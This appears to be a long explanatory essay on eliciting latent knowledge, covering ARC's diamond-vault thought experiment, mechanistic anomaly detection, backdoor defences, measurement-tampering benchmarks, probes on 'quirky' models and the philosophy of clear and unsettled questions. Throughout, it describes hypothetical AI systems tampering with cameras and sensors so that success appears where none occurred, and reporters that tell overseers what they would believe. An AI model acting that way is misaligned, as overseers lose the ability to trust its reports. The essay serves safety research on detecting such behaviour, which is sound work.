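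The AI might also have built the plant, with the correct DNA, so people would have to ask about that too. An ordinary strawberry plant grew from the seed of another one, so they can ask about each earlier plant in turn. Eventually they reach a plant that existed before the AI had done anything strange, and that plant was unambiguously a strawberry plant. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with approaches that try to learn which patterns of atoms to classify as strawberries.

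### How an unsettled question becomes a clear one

In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the footage of the diamond left three possibilities: an untouched stone (0.80), a glass fake (0.15) and a stone whose atoms a machine had replaced (0.05). If the owner asks whether it is still the same diamond, the question has no answer in the third case. The owner can instead ask whether the stone looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That question has an answer in all three cases, which is yes for the untouched stone (0.80) and no for the other two (0.20 combined).

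This test works because people only have to recognise the one kind of history they already know. They don't need a rule for everything else that could happen to a diamond. In the strange case, they can say that the normal explanation is false without deciding what to call the result.

Whether the normal causal explanation holds is a different question from the owner's original one, and the answer can be "no" in harmless cases as well as disasters. A patient with a surgical implant that restores lost memories might say "Paris" because of the implant. The usual explanation of the answer would be false, though nothing has gone wrong. Similarly, the owner of the vault might not mind if the diamond had new carbon atoms. Asking the causal question identifies cases that need another look, but people still have to decide what they care about.

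### Defining the usual reason by its mechanism

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano published in November 2022 to describe his work with Xu, tries to replace the normal story in people's heads with something a program could check. The developer collects a trusted set of episodes in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. They then look for the mechanism inside the predictor that produces these reassuring forecasts, and call it the normal reason. When a new plan also leads to a reassuring forecast, they check whether the same mechanism produced it.

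One of the post's toy problems illustrates this in the Game of Life. One sensor watches the cell at (25, 25) and another watches the cell at (75, 75). In every trusted episode where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled diagonally from one to the other. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 200 steps to travel 50 cells. In a new episode, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing, so the readings match those from the trusted episodes but have a different explanation.

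For the vault, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same even though the arrangement of atoms has changed. If the thief tampers with the camera, the light no longer comes from the stone. Even a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom fails the check, because a diamond normally keeps its structure when the forces between its atoms resist small disturbances, and here someone engineered an enormous disturbance that left the structure unchanged. Christiano suggests that if a thief could act so that the diamond kept appearing for the normal reason, one could reasonably define that action as "not stealing the diamond".

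This method checks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, which are what an ordinary anomaly detector flags. A strange input can therefore pass if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking input can fail if the model handles it unusually. No one has to understand the explanation, as long as a program can find it and check whether it applies. This condition is hard to meet because ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

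### Allowing for several mechanisms

A real predictor would probably have many mechanisms that lead it to forecast a safe diamond, and some tampering might have slipped into the trusted set. The post therefore proposes a cautious rule. Suppose that mechanisms 1 to *N* are separate and produce the reassuring forecast with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ on the trusted set. The developer does not know which of them are bad, but believes that the bad ones account for at most a small fraction *ε* of the total. A set *S* of mechanisms is "plausibly good" if

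the sum of *p*ₖ over *S* ≥ (1 − *ε*)(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ).

For each new forecast, the program works out how much of the effect each plausibly good set explains, and takes the lowest figure as the score. Suppose that four mechanisms account for the reassuring forecasts in these invented proportions:

| Mechanism | Share of reassuring forecasts |
|---|---|
| Nobody approaches the vault | 70% |
| The lock stops a thief | 20% |
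| The alarm scares a thief away | 9.5% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.5% |

If *ε* is 1%, a plausibly good set must cover at least 99%. Only the set of all four mechanisms and the set of three without tampering do. When the alarm saves the diamond, both sets explain the forecast completely, so the forecast passes. When the forecast results from tampering, the smaller set explains none of it, so the score is zero.

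If *ε* is 0.1%, the program can't leave out tampering, so tampered forecasts pass. If *ε* is 10%, it can leave out the alarm, so a genuine rescue looks suspicious. In ARC's extreme example, a billion equally important mechanisms produce the forecast and *ε* is one in a billion. The program can then leave out any one of them, so it could flag an ordinary episode. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable, for instance by making *ε* smaller.

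### A harmless defence that nobody has seen before

Suppose the AI stops a thief in a new way, by vibrating the floor so that the thief's drill cannot grip. None of the four mechanisms in the table produced this forecast, so no plausibly good set explains any of it, and the score is zero, the same as for tampering. ARC treats this as a much more severe problem than ordinary false alarms, because people want a capable AI precisely so that it can find defences they haven't thought of. Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, thought that wanting things done for unusual reasons was the typical important case.

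The informal version of the test works better, as long as people ask about the right part of the history. It is still true that the stone looks the same as yesterday because it is the same stone and nothing has happened to it. People may not understand why nobody took it, and Christiano and colleagues accept this. They want to distinguish cases where people are really safe for incomprehensible reasons from cases where the camera shows happy people but everyone is dead.

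Tracing the history further back helped with the strawberry, where it led from a doubtful object to a clear one, but with the vibrating floor it leads from the clear fact that the stone is undisturbed to an obscure one. Anyone applying the test must therefore decide how far back to look, and the distance differs from case to case. Some defences also interfere with the object itself. If the AI lowers the diamond beneath the floor for ten seconds while the thief is in the room, something has happened to the diamond, and the owner would need to ask a further question, such as whether the stone that came back up is the one that went down.

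ARC proposes using more than one sensor to identify the right point in the causal history. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of a camera. If the thief never came or the AI stopped him, both readings are normal because the diamond is in its place. If a thief tampers with the camera and the plate, both readings are normal without the diamond being in its place. The program should therefore look for the point where the causal histories of the two readings meet.

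Suppose the diamond stays in 80% of the trusted episodes, and both sensors give normal readings exactly when it stays. If the readings were independent, both would be normal in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of episodes. Both are actually normal in 80%, and the presence or absence of the diamond explains the difference of 16 percentage points. Any acceptable explanation must include this link and also explain each reading separately in the new episode. The vibrating floor passes because it keeps the diamond in place, and the diamond's presence accounts for the agreement. Under tampering, the program can explain each reading by the thief's interference but leave out any link from the interference to the agreement between the readings. The agreement remains unexplained, so the program flags the episode.

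The trusted set must include episodes in which the diamond visibly disappears, because otherwise both readings would always be normal, leaving no variation to explain. With only these two sensors, the causal histories of the readings may already meet at any object with the right appearance and weight, including a good fake. More sensors would narrow this down, and Christiano expects to need a much richer set of relationships than two readings can provide. In 2022, ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

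### Choosing the trusted set

The developer's choice of episodes determines what counts as normal. If the set contains only quiet nights, the program may flag even an episode in which a lock stops a thief. Bad events that are too common in the set become part of the normal explanation. For example, a museum might display a replica whenever the diamond is out for cleaning, which is 5% of the time. If a developer collects footage there without knowing this and sets *ε* at 1%, the resulting detector will accept replicas.

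A developer might base the detector only on episodes from before any powerful AI was running the vault. Those episodes are easier to trust, but they are the least likely to contain the defences that a powerful AI would invent. Adding later episodes would make the detector more tolerant of such defences, if someone could establish that the diamond was really safe in those episodes.

### Different histories, similar computation

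The formal method also relies on the predictor to handle normal and abnormal histories differently. *Is ELK enough?* (2022) describes a predictor that might not. Suppose that some plans replace what the observers see with a simulation containing its own diamond. A simple predictor could use a single variable for "the diamond", which tracks the simulated diamond whenever a plan leads into the simulation. It would still forecast the footage correctly, but its answer to whether the real diamond is still there would be based on the simulated one, and would be yes whatever had happened to the real one. A check on the predictor's mechanism might find nothing unusual, even though the history in the world is completely different from the normal one.

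The steps of a computation may look much alike even when the reasons for its result differ. One quick test of whether a number *n* is prime is to choose another number *a*, raise it to the power *n* − 1, divide by *n* and check whether the remainder is 1. A prime passes for every *a* that is not a multiple of it. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every *a* that shares no factor with it, because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. The calculation is the same sequence of multiplications in both cases, so learning that 561 passes for an unusual reason requires a different check, such as looking for a factor.

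### What ARC and others have found since

One of the practical problems in Christiano's post is detecting a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a special input called a trigger. ARC later studied a formal version in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker alters a function so that its output changes on a randomly chosen trigger but almost nowhere else, and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it is given as an input. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, though, no efficient defence works for every function that a circuit of moderate size can compute. This result doesn't rule out an efficient defence for the networks that ordinary training produces.

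Experiments on trained language models have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models that follow different rules depending on whose name appears in the question. Detectors were trained on the models' internal features to flag test cases that differed substantially from the training cases. They separated the two kinds of case well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. These detectors compare patterns of activity and don't find explanations in ARC's sense, so their failures are stronger evidence against current tools than against the definition.

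ARC turned to finding explanations. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the narrower goal of predicting a network's outputs from its structure more accurately than one could by running it on random inputs. Random inputs are a poor way to study rare events, because 10,000 runs will miss a one-in-a-million event about 99% of the time. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the conjecture behind this work, called the matching sampling principle, is that a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

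In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* showed that this is possible for multilayer perceptrons with random weights, a simple family of networks that pass numbers through a series of layers. For wide networks of this type, the structural estimates were significantly better than random sampling. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on them. But a network with random weights has not learned anything about diamonds, so these results don't yet provide a "usual reason" for a trained predictor's forecast. ARC acknowledges in the post that training frontier models this way is still a long way off.

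Critics doubt that anyone can find such explanations for large trained models, and David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025) sets out the difficulties. One reason for optimism in that debate is that training finds underlying theories without being told when to look for them. For example, a model doesn't need to memorise separately that apples fall and that pears fall. A search for explanations might find such theories in the same way.

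In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, described the plan as two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding such an explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still believes that explaining the regularities people observe would help to define training objectives in terms of what causes those regularities, which is the idea behind the test for the vault. ARC has spent little time on that step recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

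## How experiments separate trusted cases from the rest

To test an elicitation method, researchers need some examples with labels they trust and some harder examples to try it on. The rule they use to divide the two is a practical definition of a clear case, even if they don't call it that. They usually know the answers to the harder examples too, but withhold them from the method so they can score it.

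### Early benchmarks (2023)

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the "quirky" models used in the anomaly-detection experiments for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They further trained each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's labels marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

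Mallen and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on trusted examples, which were Alice's from the easiest quarter of each set. The hardest test applied the probes to Bob's examples from the most difficult quarter. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. It therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two probes. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

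Alice's label is both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on the trusted labels could learn to track either. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob, so what a probe learned depended partly on the choice of layer. The trusted set also helped methods that ignore labels. One of them recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when it learned from all the examples.

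In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment on a recurrent network, which reads text using a running memory of fixed size. Probes trained on Alice's easy examples again scored above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones.

Mallen and colleagues trust easy examples because a person could verify whether the model told the truth. But they ranked difficulty by measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city, which are closer to measures of familiarity than of how easily a person could verify the answer. The wording of some questions is also a problem. One task asks whether Bob thinks a certain city is a regional capital, and Bob assumes that the most populous city is the capital. When that assumption is wrong, a model that says yes about the most populous city is arguably answering the question correctly,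 even though the city is not the capital.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes four datasets, one of which is closer to the SmartVault. Measurement tampering means making several measurements indicate success when the desired result has not occurred. Each example in this dataset is a short program with a list called "vault" that initially contains a Diamond object. A protector and a robber then run commands that may change the list. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and still make all three indicate success, for instance by leaving a hard rock in the vault and overwriting the other two measurements.

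Trusted programs use only 29 easy templates, which the researchers wrote so that no measurement is positive when the diamond is missing. Untrusted programs can also use 76 hard templates. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives, in which every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. A method is given all the measurements but no labels showing which positives are fake. Limiting trusted programs to easy templates is a version of the normal-cause test, because in the trusted set a positive measurement always goes with a real diamond, and people can follow the commands well enough to rule out tampering.

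One of the methods trains a probe to recognise programs whose measurements disagree, since failed tampering may resemble successful tampering. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues write in their text that the methods do not come close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in their summary table they list four that do. On a dataset of programming problems, no method significantly closed the gap. The trusted functions in that dataset had at most four lines, because length served as a rough measure of what a person could check, and the researchers had removed any short function that was wrong but passed some of its tests.

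In the diamond dataset, the diamond counts as safe if any Diamond object is in the list at the end, so it would still count as safe if a program took the original and inserted a new one. Roger and colleagues also left out of the test set those programs in which the diamond is safe and every measurement is positive, but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. They did so because detecting either diamonds or tampering would remove the incentive to tamper. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that the scores do not show whether a method has learned to detect if there is a diamond or if all the measurements are positive only because of it.

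Another of their datasets may contain unsettled questions by accident. It consists of stories in which an AI describes its plan for reaching a profit target, and the label indicates whether the company's account really holds the money at the deadline. The stories stop before the AI carries out the plan, and GPT-4 assigned the labels. A fictional company has no bank account to inspect, so some labels may have no fact to match.

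### Labels that describe the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, doesn't require a trusted set. Each training prompt describes the evaluator whose judgement determined the feedback. After training, the researchers describe to the model a better evaluator than any in the training prompts and hope it will behave accordingly. The held-out cases are therefore descriptions of stricter evaluators, and the questions can stay the same. In effect, the researchers accept that training may produce a human simulator and try to choose which human it simulates.

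One experiment used one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer, and the model must say whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*:

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage. Because *s* averages 1, a model without access to the label gets the same average reward for agreeing with a wrong answer as for correcting it. A model with access to the label gets more reward by correcting the user when *s* is below 1 and agreeing when it is above 1.

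In the final test, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility. Models trained with accurate labels agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without labels to 73.8% with accurate labels. These averages cover different outcomes, since the model learned to follow the label in six of the nine training runs and kept agreeing too readily in the other three.

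This was a fairly gentle test of generalisation. For half of the training range, correcting the user already earned a higher reward, so the final label only continued a trend the model had seen. The researchers also chose which saved version of each model to keep by checking its behaviour at *s* = 0.25, which is inside the held-out range.

In a second experiment, researchers trained a model on political writing labeled with one of four partisan viewpoints, then asked it to write under an "unbiased" label. Even-handedness rose from 49.8% without labels to 64.8%. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, though it refused to answer more often. Two closely related AI models wrote the training texts and graded the results, which may have inflated the gain. This experiment has little bearing on narrow elicitation because political balance is not a fact that someone could learn directly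 from a full account of events. The addition experiment does concern clear cases, but anyone can check them.

The method marks clear cases with a verification test whose strength can be adjusted. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* raises the possibility that a model may interpret each label by the evaluators used in training and discount a hypothetical standard. That would fit the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, since good behaviour under the training labels does not determine behaviour under a new one. If a question is unsettled, even a perfect evaluator could not answer yes or no, and the addition experiment allows the model only those two answers.

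### Truth probes with a third answer

A probe that can only answer "true" or "false" will misclassify anything that is neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore built one with three answers and tested it on 16 models. They define the answers by how strongly a model's knowledge *K* supports a statement *φ*:

- true if *P*(*φ* | *K*) ≥ *ζ*
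- false if *P*(not *φ* | *K*) ≥ *ξ*
- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds, *ζ* and *ξ*.

The true and false statements link a city to a country, a drug to a disease, or a word to its meaning, and the researchers took the facts from databases and a dictionary. They used only simple statements like these so that each would be unambiguously true or false and could be checked. This choice combines the verification test with an assumption that people would agree. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The held-out cases include statements from a different subject, so a probe might be trained on cities and tested on drugs.

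The probe examines every word of a statement, because the evidence for its truth may appear before the end. It combines three classifiers, one for each answer, and a further step can return several answers when the evidence doesn't single one out. It outperformed the two-answer probes and transferred better to new subjects. The two-answer probes often confidently classified statements about invented cities as true or false. The internal directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a statement could score low for truth without scoring high for falsehood.

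By these definitions, though, "neither" describes the model's knowledge. If the model learned more, *K* would change and the statement might become true or false, whereas a question that the facts leave unsettled would remain unsettled. Someone who knew every city on Earth would know that Staakess does not exist. Philosophers still disagree about the truth value of statements like this. Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions would make the claim about Staakess false, while P. F. Strawson held that such statements are neither true nor false. But they disagree about how to classify the sentence, not about which cities exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested and underspecified claims as reasons for having a third answer, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to validate their invented examples as stand-ins for ambiguous facts.

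The true statements also turned out to include some doubtful cases. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) reused these statements in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* to study how easily the judgments of 21 models change. They put 100 statements about fictional or newly invented things before a question, then checked whether the model still accepted true statements it had accepted without them. When the added statements described invented cities, the median model stopped accepting just over half of those true statements. When they described familiar fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, it stopped accepting 27%.

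The withdrawn statements included "A violin is a string," which the dataset labels true. It is true if "string" means a stringed instrument and false if it means a piece of cord. Borderline relations of this kind appeared among the withdrawn statements for 12 of the 21 models, and names with several possible referents, such as Lima, appeared for 10. The analysis was exploratory, and another AI model proposed the themes. Still, it suggests that a dictionary entry does not make a case clear by itself, and that some apparent instability may be a reasonable response to an ambiguous sentence.

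*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026), a follow-up, treats "neither" as suspended judgement. It scores a belief's stability by having the model take as given other statements it doesn't reject, and finding the proportion that leave the belief above a threshold. For example, if a model thinks Oslo is probably in Norway but hasn't ruled out Sweden, its belief is fragile. Across 12 models, the median stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for word definitions. The scores for medicine and definitions are almost the same, although the paper describes the medical statements as requiring specialist knowledge and the definitions as comparatively ambiguous. The measure can show that a belief is fragile, but not whether the cause is ignorance or an unclear concept.

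### What the datasets leave out

Most of these experiments involve a hidden fact that the experimenters know, so the experiments are good tests of whether a method can recover such a fact. Training on clear cases seems to help. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements were generally better at judging answers to a broad multiple-choice exam than probes trained on the exam's own questions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that censor their answers. This setup is more natural than training a model to imitate Bob, but the target is still knowledge that a model has and doesn't report.

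A question can also be unclear even when every example has a definite label. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers asked a model which of two poems was better, but secretly counted the one that mentioned the sun as the right answer. Their method, which uses no human labels, did no better than guessing. The question didn't include the rule, so only someone who already knew it could have found the right labels.

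Canavan and colleagues come closest to testing unsettled questions, by mixing school mathematics with political claims. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but gave almost as confident scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. The share would be 100% if a method gave every political claim the same middling score and both sets of scores had the same average. No method without access to the correct labels reached 60%, so if the averages were equal, the political scores spread at least 80% as widely as the mathematical ones.

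Even a good result on this dataset would be hard to interpret. Canavan and colleagues found that some methods distinguished examples by their source dataset. A method could therefore learn to give middling scores to anything that sounds political, without detecting that a question has no settled answer.

### Building a dataset of unsettled questions

A better dataset would keep the subject and style constant and change only what settles the question. The vault provides a simple example:

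| What the model learns about the stone | Is it a diamond? | Is it the diamond the owner put there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has touched it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief replaced it with glass | No | No |
| A coin toss decided between the first two, and the result is unknown | Settled but unknown | Settled but unknown |
| A machine replaced its atoms one by one | Yes | Unsettled |

In the last row, the same story gives a definite answer to one question and none to the other, so a model can't succeed just by recognising strange stories. The coin toss tests whether the model can distinguish a question whose answer is unknown from one that has no definite answer. Similar sets could test other concepts, for example by asking whether a rebuilt house is the same house or whether a half-finished bridge is a bridge.

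Researchers could label the items with the agreement test, and move an item to the hidden facts if further information removes the readers' doubts.

The researchers would also need to label ambiguous and vague language separately. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with uncertain limits. The sentence about the violin is ambiguous, and specifying the meaning of "string" resolves it. "Tall" is vague, because specifying that it refers to height does not settle whether a man of middling height is tall. The distinction matters because a good reporter should respond to ambiguity by asking which meaning the questioner intended, and to vagueness by saying that the word does not determine an answer.

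Each unsettled item should also have a second version with an added rule. For example, the question might specify that a stone remains the same diamond only if it keeps its original atoms, which changes the answer for the last row to no. A model that answers "unsettled" to both versions has probably learned to react to the topic.

So far this would test only a model's answers to direct questions. To test elicitation, researchers could make a quirky version in which Alice answers "yes", "no" or "unsettled" correctly, while Bob answers "yes" whenever the correct answer is "unsettled". They would train a probe on Alice's easy items and test it on Bob's hard ones. The two groups should involve different concepts, such as heaps and half-built bridges for training, and diamonds and rebuilt houses for testing. Otherwise the probe could memorise which words tend to appear in unsettled cases.

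The scoring must distinguish not knowing the answer from there being no answer. One way is to ask for the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unsettled", then add up their squared differences from the right label. Lower scores are better. For the coin toss, an honest report is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the stone turns out to be the original, the label is (1, 0, 0) and this report scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, while a report of (0, 0, 1) would score 2. For the question about the owner's diamond after the atoms have changed, the label is (0, 0, 1), so (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 1.5 and (0, 0, 1) scores 0.

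## Whether the boundary can be stated without circularity

Someone has to decide which questions in a dataset get the label "unsettled". That person needs a notion of a clear case before labelling starts, and it is easy to explain that notion circularly.

### Three loops

Under Christiano and colleagues' definition, a narrow question has an answer that would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. This is informative if we can tell who understands without first settling the answer, but circular if understanding includes knowing the right answer. For example, a viewer who is sure that the stone with replaced atoms is still the owner's diamond could say that anyone who disagrees doesn't understand what happened, and conclude that the answer is unambiguous to everyone who does. A viewer who is sure of the opposite could do the same.

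A developer might skip the definition and train a classifier to recognise clear cases, using examples that people have already labelled clear or unclear. People can label these examples without defining clarity, just as they label pictures for a cat classifier without defining "cat". For instance, they can recognise that an open theft is a clear case. But they can't label plans whose results nobody can picture, so the classifier has to extrapolate from the labelled examples, and nobody can check the result.

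The owner could also ask the reporter whether a question is clear, but that answer would have to be honest too. If a machine has replaced the diamond's atoms and the footage looks normal, a human simulator will report, as a viewer would conclude, that it is clear whose diamond it is. A direct translator may also have trouble, because the predictor may contain nothing to translate. To forecast camera images, the predictor has to track the stone, but it has no obvious need to track whether people would be unsure whether a word applies.

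### Who judges, and under what conditions

Philosophers have studied the first of these difficulties in connection with colour. According to the encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories*, Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts such as red. Roughly, a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions, and we can know this equivalence without investigation.

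"Clear case" seems to be a concept of this kind. A question about a situation is clear if and only if normal observers who had learned the facts would all give the same definite verdict. Because the condition is about what observers would say, a vault that nobody ever inspects can contain a clear case, just as a stone that nobody has seen can be red. Christiano and colleagues similarly describe the facts they want a model to report as ones that the camera misses but that would lead people to judge a forecast differently if they found out.

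Such a formula is informative only if "normal" has an independent meaning. If normal conditions are whatever conditions make red things, and only red things, look red, the formula is true but uninformative about colour, since the same could be written about magnets. Crispin Wright, who developed a related account, therefore requires a substantial description of the conditions. The lecture notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and & self-knowledge* (2004) list this "substantiality requirement" alongside an "aprioricity requirement" that we can know the formula is true without investigation. For colour, the description might mention daylight and ordinary eyesight, neither of which depends on which objects are red.

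Wright also requires that the conditions not depend on the facts in question. He thought shape fails this requirement. Someone who walks around an object can judge whether it is square, but only if it keeps its shape in the meantime, so the description of good viewing conditions has to mention shape. The presence of the diamond fails for a similar reason. Repeated glances can establish that it stayed in the vault, but only if nobody swapped it between glances.

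Whether a case is clear could depend on people's responses even if the presence of the diamond does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes Wright's account, which asks whether a suitable person's judgements determine the facts about a quality. We want the diamond's presence to explain people's judgements, so that those who examined the stone would call it a diamond because it is one. Johnston warned that we lose such explanations if being red is nothing more than being disposed to look red. That loss would be serious for the vault, since the test of normal causes relies on the stone explaining the footage. But it seems natural to say that a case is unclear because well-informed people would hesitate over it.

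One can describe the observers and conditions for the vault without mentioning the right answer. The observers might be 100 diamond traders working without AI advice. They receive an account that never uses the word "diamond" but describes what the stone was made of at each moment, when it entered or left the vault, and what touched it. The case is clear if at least 95 of them give the same definite verdict. This rule is informative because a question that everyone expected to be clear could fail it.

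However, the account covers only the kinds of fact that its designer thought of. A similar list for a pet's health, written by someone who had never heard of molecular handedness, would leave out what kills the mirror-image dog. The designer could add "and any other relevant fact", but if "relevant" means bearing on the right answer, the account is circular again. The designer could instead count a fact as relevant if learning it would change the observers' verdicts. That condition is complete and avoids the circularity, but nobody can apply it without already knowing which facts would change the observers' minds.

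### Borderline cases of "clear"

Even with the observers and conditions fixed, "clear" is vague. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms. Before the machine has replaced any of them, the stone is clearly the owner's diamond. After the machine has replaced them all, it is unsettled whether the stone is still the owner's diamond. But it is hard to believe that replacing one particular atom ended the clarity. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that "clearly the same diamond" has borderline cases, just as "the same diamond" does.

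In his 1923 essay "Vagueness", Bertrand Russell considered the suggestion that we could make language precise by refusing to apply a word in its doubtful region, and replied that the limits of that region are themselves vague. Dividing cases into yes, no and unsettled is therefore a simplification, because it gives the unsettled region sharp limits.

A numerical rule doesn't make the boundary sharp. If the rule requires at least 95 out of 100 observers to agree, whether a case near the threshold passes depends partly on who is in the sample. A case on which 97% of all suitable people would give the same verdict passes in about 92% of surveys. With 95% agreement, a case passes in about 62% of surveys, and with 90% agreement, in about 6%.

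A labeller can deal with this by avoiding cases near the boundary. Suppose the case stays clear until the machine has replaced roughly 10% of the atoms, and the labeller calls a case clear only if replacing another 1% would leave it clear. This reduces the usable range to about 9%. Requiring the same margin for being clearly clear reduces it to about 8%, and after ten such requirements only the untouched stone is left. One margin is sensible, but adding margins indefinitely would rule out every case.

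Labellers who are choosing training examples can leave out cases within the margin. But a plan that an owner has to approve or reject may fall within the margin, and setting it aside may have drawbacks.

### Extending a safe reporter step by step

In early 2022, a group of alignment researchers argued that even a modest solution to the elicitation problem would have implausibly large consequences. Let *C* be the set of cases in which a question has a yes-or-no answer. A subset *E* contains cases that people can recognise as easy and answer perfectly. For the SmartVault, *E* might contain the plans that use only one actuator. In another example, the predictor translates Hungarian essays into English, the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and *E* contains essays with a child's vocabulary.

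The researchers asked what would follow if a method that learns from labelled cases in *E* guaranteed both that its reporter is always conservative and that the reporter answers yes in at least one case outside *E*. Without the second guarantee the problem would be trivial, because a reporter that memorised its training labels and answered no to everything else would satisfy the first.

The argument then runs as follows:

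1. The method produces a reporter that answers yes in some new case. Since a conservative reporter is never wrong when it answers yes, this case now has a reliable label.
2. The developer adds the case to *E* and runs the method again, perhaps with a new predictor trained on different sensor data.
3. The developer combines the reporters by answering yes whenever at least one of them does. Each is conservative, so the combination is too.
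4. The developer repeats these steps until no case with a true answer of yes remains outside *E*.

Suppose five plans use one to five actuators, the diamond is safe under all of them except the fourth, and people understand only the first. If each new reporter adds one plan, three rounds are enough to cover the second, third and fifth, and the combined reporter still answers no for the fourth.

The argument also assumes that the developer can always find another predictor whose internal steps contain something useful about the question, whatever the current size of *E*. The method needs such predictors because a reporter can't extract what the predictor doesn't compute. The developer might get new ones by changing the task, for instance to predicting the bottom half of each video frame from the top half. The researchers did not prove that this assumption holds or that the process converges.

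The researchers thought the result was too good to be true because people extend concepts according to their purposes. At a paragliding event, for instance, the organisers sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed, but then an experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. Several ways of adjusting the categories were consistent with the facts, and the organisers chose the one that suited their purposes. To answer in every case, a reporter would have to make such choices as people would, even though all its labels concerned plain matters of fact. The researchers could not see where it would have learned what people care about.

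They also didn't think a developer could avoid the problem by having the reporter stop before the situation got too strange. They thought that to know when to stop, the reporter would have to recognise that people would revise their concept if they understood the situation, and that this required the same knowledge of people's purposes. They suspected that no method could offer both guarantees from a finite set of easy labels, but acknowledged that they had no formal proof. Their suspicion doesn't extend to machine learning without a safety guarantee, or to people working out a network's concepts by studying it piece by piece.

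### Objections and replies

One critic pointed out that steady improvement need not lead to complete coverage. For example, suppose a classifier can judge simple Hungarian essays of up to 100,000 characters, and a developer adds a rule that deletes a blank space from the end of an essay and tries again. Applying the rule once lets the classifier judge some essays of 100,001 characters, applying it twice adds some of 100,002, and so on forever. But the classifier never learns to judge an essay of more than 100,000 characters that ends in a full stop.

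The researchers accepted this and suggested a stronger guarantee, under which each round must solve a fixed share of the remaining cases. If the share were 10%, less than 1% of the original cases would remain after 44 rounds. But this guarantee requires much more than one new case per round, so assuming it weakens the claim that even a modest solution leads to complete coverage.

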